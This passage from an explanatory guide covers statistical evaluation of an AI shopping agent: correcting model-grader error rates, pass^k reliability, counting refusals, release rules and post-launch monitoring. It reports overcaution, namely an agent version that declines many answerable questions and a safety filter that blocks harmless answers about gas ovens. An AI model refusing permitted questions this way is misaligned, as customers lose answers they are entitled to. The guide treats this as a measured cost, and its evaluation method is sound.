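Staff can't check 3,000 claims for every new version, so the shop will want a model grader. Suppose that for the next version the grader marks 5% of claims as false. Some of these will be true, and the grader will have missed some false ones. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. If q is the share of claims it flags, the true error rate p is

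p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, the estimated share of false claims is 0.02/0.87, or about 2.3%. That means 69 of the 3,000 claims are false, and the grader flags 62 of them. It also flags 3% of the 2,931 true claims, or 88, so more than half of its 150 flags are false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The shop estimates the two rates by having people label some claims that the grader has also judged. The International Network also advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

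When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends mostly on the specificity. If the specificity were 96% instead of 97%, the corrected rate would fall to 1.2%, and if it were 98%, the rate would rise to 3.4%. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the shop needs people to label about 1,100 true claims. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labelling between true and false claims so that the confidence interval is as short as possible. By their formula, the shop should label about 24 true claims for every false one, which helps because false claims are hard to find.

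Checking a shop's grader on a small sample isn't enough. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if two comments by scientific reviewers made a similar point. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. But with only 94 different pairs, the true specificity could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. A grader with a specificity of 95% would flag 5% of claims even if the shopping agent never made a mistake.

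The same paper offers a practical way to combine all this uncertainty. The shop would draw whole products at random from the test with replacement, draw new values for the grader's two rates, and recalculate the error rate. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

A grader's measured specificity also applies only to the agent whose answers it judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler applied one model's correction to both, a comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence. The shop should therefore relabel a sample whenever it changes the model behind its agent.

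The shop should check prices with software, which can compare two numbers without error, instead of a model grader. At a true error rate of 0.25%, a grader with 97% specificity would flag 3.2% of claims, nearly all of them wrongly. For other claims, staff can recheck all 150 flags to remove the false alarms, so that the shop only has to estimate how many errors the grader missed.

### Repeating the purchases

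An agent that fills the right cart once may fail with the same request an hour later. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs and k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them avoid the failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. The shop calculates this for every task and takes the average.

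Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^3 scores. An agent that always completes eight tasks out of ten and never the other two has a success rate and a pass^3 of 80%. An agent that completes each task in four runs out of five also has a success rate of 80%, but its pass^3 is 40%. The shop can avoid giving the first agent the kinds of order it fails, but it can't predict which orders the second will get wrong.

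In the original test, GPT-4o, which is now long out of date, completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^8 (the chance of completing a task in all eight attempts) was about 25%. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have completed some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

A shopper who buys one vacuum depends on one attempt, so the plain success rate is still the right figure for estimating expected losses. A high pass^k also doesn't mean that purchases are safe, because five runs of a task will probably miss a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

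The shop should run these tests with the settings customers will get. One such setting is "temperature", which controls how random a model's wording is. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero to isolate other causes of variation, but Miller advises against changing it to get steadier scores, because the test then measures a different system from the one in use.

The test also needs a customer. A language model can play this role cheaply, but Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde cite research in which simulated customers were more cooperative than people, and agents mostly had higher success rates with them. In another study they cite, replacing the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly nine percentage points. The shop should use the same simulated customer when it compares versions of the agent, and have staff who haven't worked on the agent play some of the customers.

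### Counting refusals

An agent that refuses every question makes no false claims, so the shop has to report abstentions as well as errors, and separate questions that have an answer from those that don't. Here are invented results for two versions of the agent on 1,000 questions about single facts.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 846 | 729 |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 18 | 3 |
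| Answerable questions: declined | 36 | 168 |
| Unanswerable questions: declined | 80 | 99 |
| Unanswerable questions: invented answer | 20 | 1 |

Version B cuts errors from 38 to 4, but it answers only 81% of answerable questions correctly, down from 94%. If the shop counted only errors, it would miss the 132 extra customers who left without an answer the agent could have given.

B may still be the better choice. With the gain and loss invented earlier for product questions, A loses $33.70 over the test and B earns $28.45, so A is better only if each needless refusal costs more than about 47 cents.

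IMDA's guidance also covers testing whether safety filters make an application too cautious. A filter that blocks the word "gas" may stop bad advice about boilers but also prevent the agent from saying which ovens run on gas. This kind of fault causes refusals concentrated in one category.

### Deciding on release

IMDA advises organisations to set their thresholds before testing and says that no single baseline suits every application. The shop's rule for letting the agent answer questions might have four conditions:

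1. For each kind of claim, the upper end of the interval is below the limit, after allowing for shared products and the grader's mistakes.
2. The sealed safety questions produce no dangerous answer and no missing warning.
3. The agent correctly answers at least 85% of answerable questions.
4. It declines or corrects at least 95% of questions with no answer or a false premise.

Version B would fail the third condition. The shop could lower that threshold to 80% after seeing the result, and might be right to, but it should record the change and the reason. Otherwise it will end up adjusting the rule to fit whatever the agent can do.

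Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. A shop can let the agent answer questions first, then fill carts for customers to approve, and finally place orders itself. The test for placing orders should count whole purchases, and it takes about 2,500 without an error to rule out an error rate of 0.12% or higher. Few shops would run that many by hand, but they can count how often the agent's cart is wrong during the stage when customers approve each one. Customers won't notice every mistake, so staff also have to check a sample of approved carts.

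Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence of reliability. An agent whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test. If the developers make small changes and retest it with new questions until it passes, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The shop should report the number of failed attempts and require a larger sample after several of them.

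*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that deployment decisions change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the grader. The shop can check for this by randomly splitting the products into two halves, applying the rule to each, and regrading some answers with a second model. If the measured error rates differ widely, the shop needs more data before it releases anything.

### Testing again after release

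A good test result may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions, the feed supplier or the refund policy. After any such change, the shop should ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the results question by question, as Miller recommends.

Suppose that, on the same 1,000 questions, the old version gets 22 wrong and the new one 12. Judged by the totals alone, this difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose both versions failed 10 of the same questions, the old one alone failed 12 others, and the new one alone failed 2. The versions then differ on only 14 questions, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The shop should then read the two new failures, because one of them may involve a safety risk, such as a wrong answer about a heater.

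A shop needs to update its test when its catalogue changes. If it starts selling air fryers, it needs to add questions about them, because its vacuum questions won't show whether the agent confuses two fryers. It also needs to update the answers to old questions whose facts have changed.

Live traffic will still differ from any test, so checks need to continue after launch. Software can compare the price, stock level and product code in every answer with the record before the customer sees it. Staff can check a random sample of the other claims, say 50 a day. If the normal error rate is 0.25%, a day's sample will contain two or more errors about once in 140 days, so two is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If a faulty update raises the rate to 5%, the alarm has a 72% chance of going off on the first day.

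A small daily sample can't quickly detect a rise in the error rate from 0.25% to 0.5%, and it could easily miss a serious fault that affects one oven. Resaro therefore suggests also collecting live questions that are as different as possible from the original test questions and writing correct answers for them. The shop should keep these separate from the random sample, because questions chosen for being unusual can't be used to estimate the normal error rate. Complaints and returns belong in this second group too. Each confirmed error should become a permanent test question, along with several similar ones, so that the developers can't pass by fixing a single answer.

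The shop also needs to decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. For a wrong price, the software can withhold the number and link to the product page. For a dangerous answer, the agent should stop answering questions about that category until someone has found the cause, and the shop should search its logs for every customer who received the same advice.
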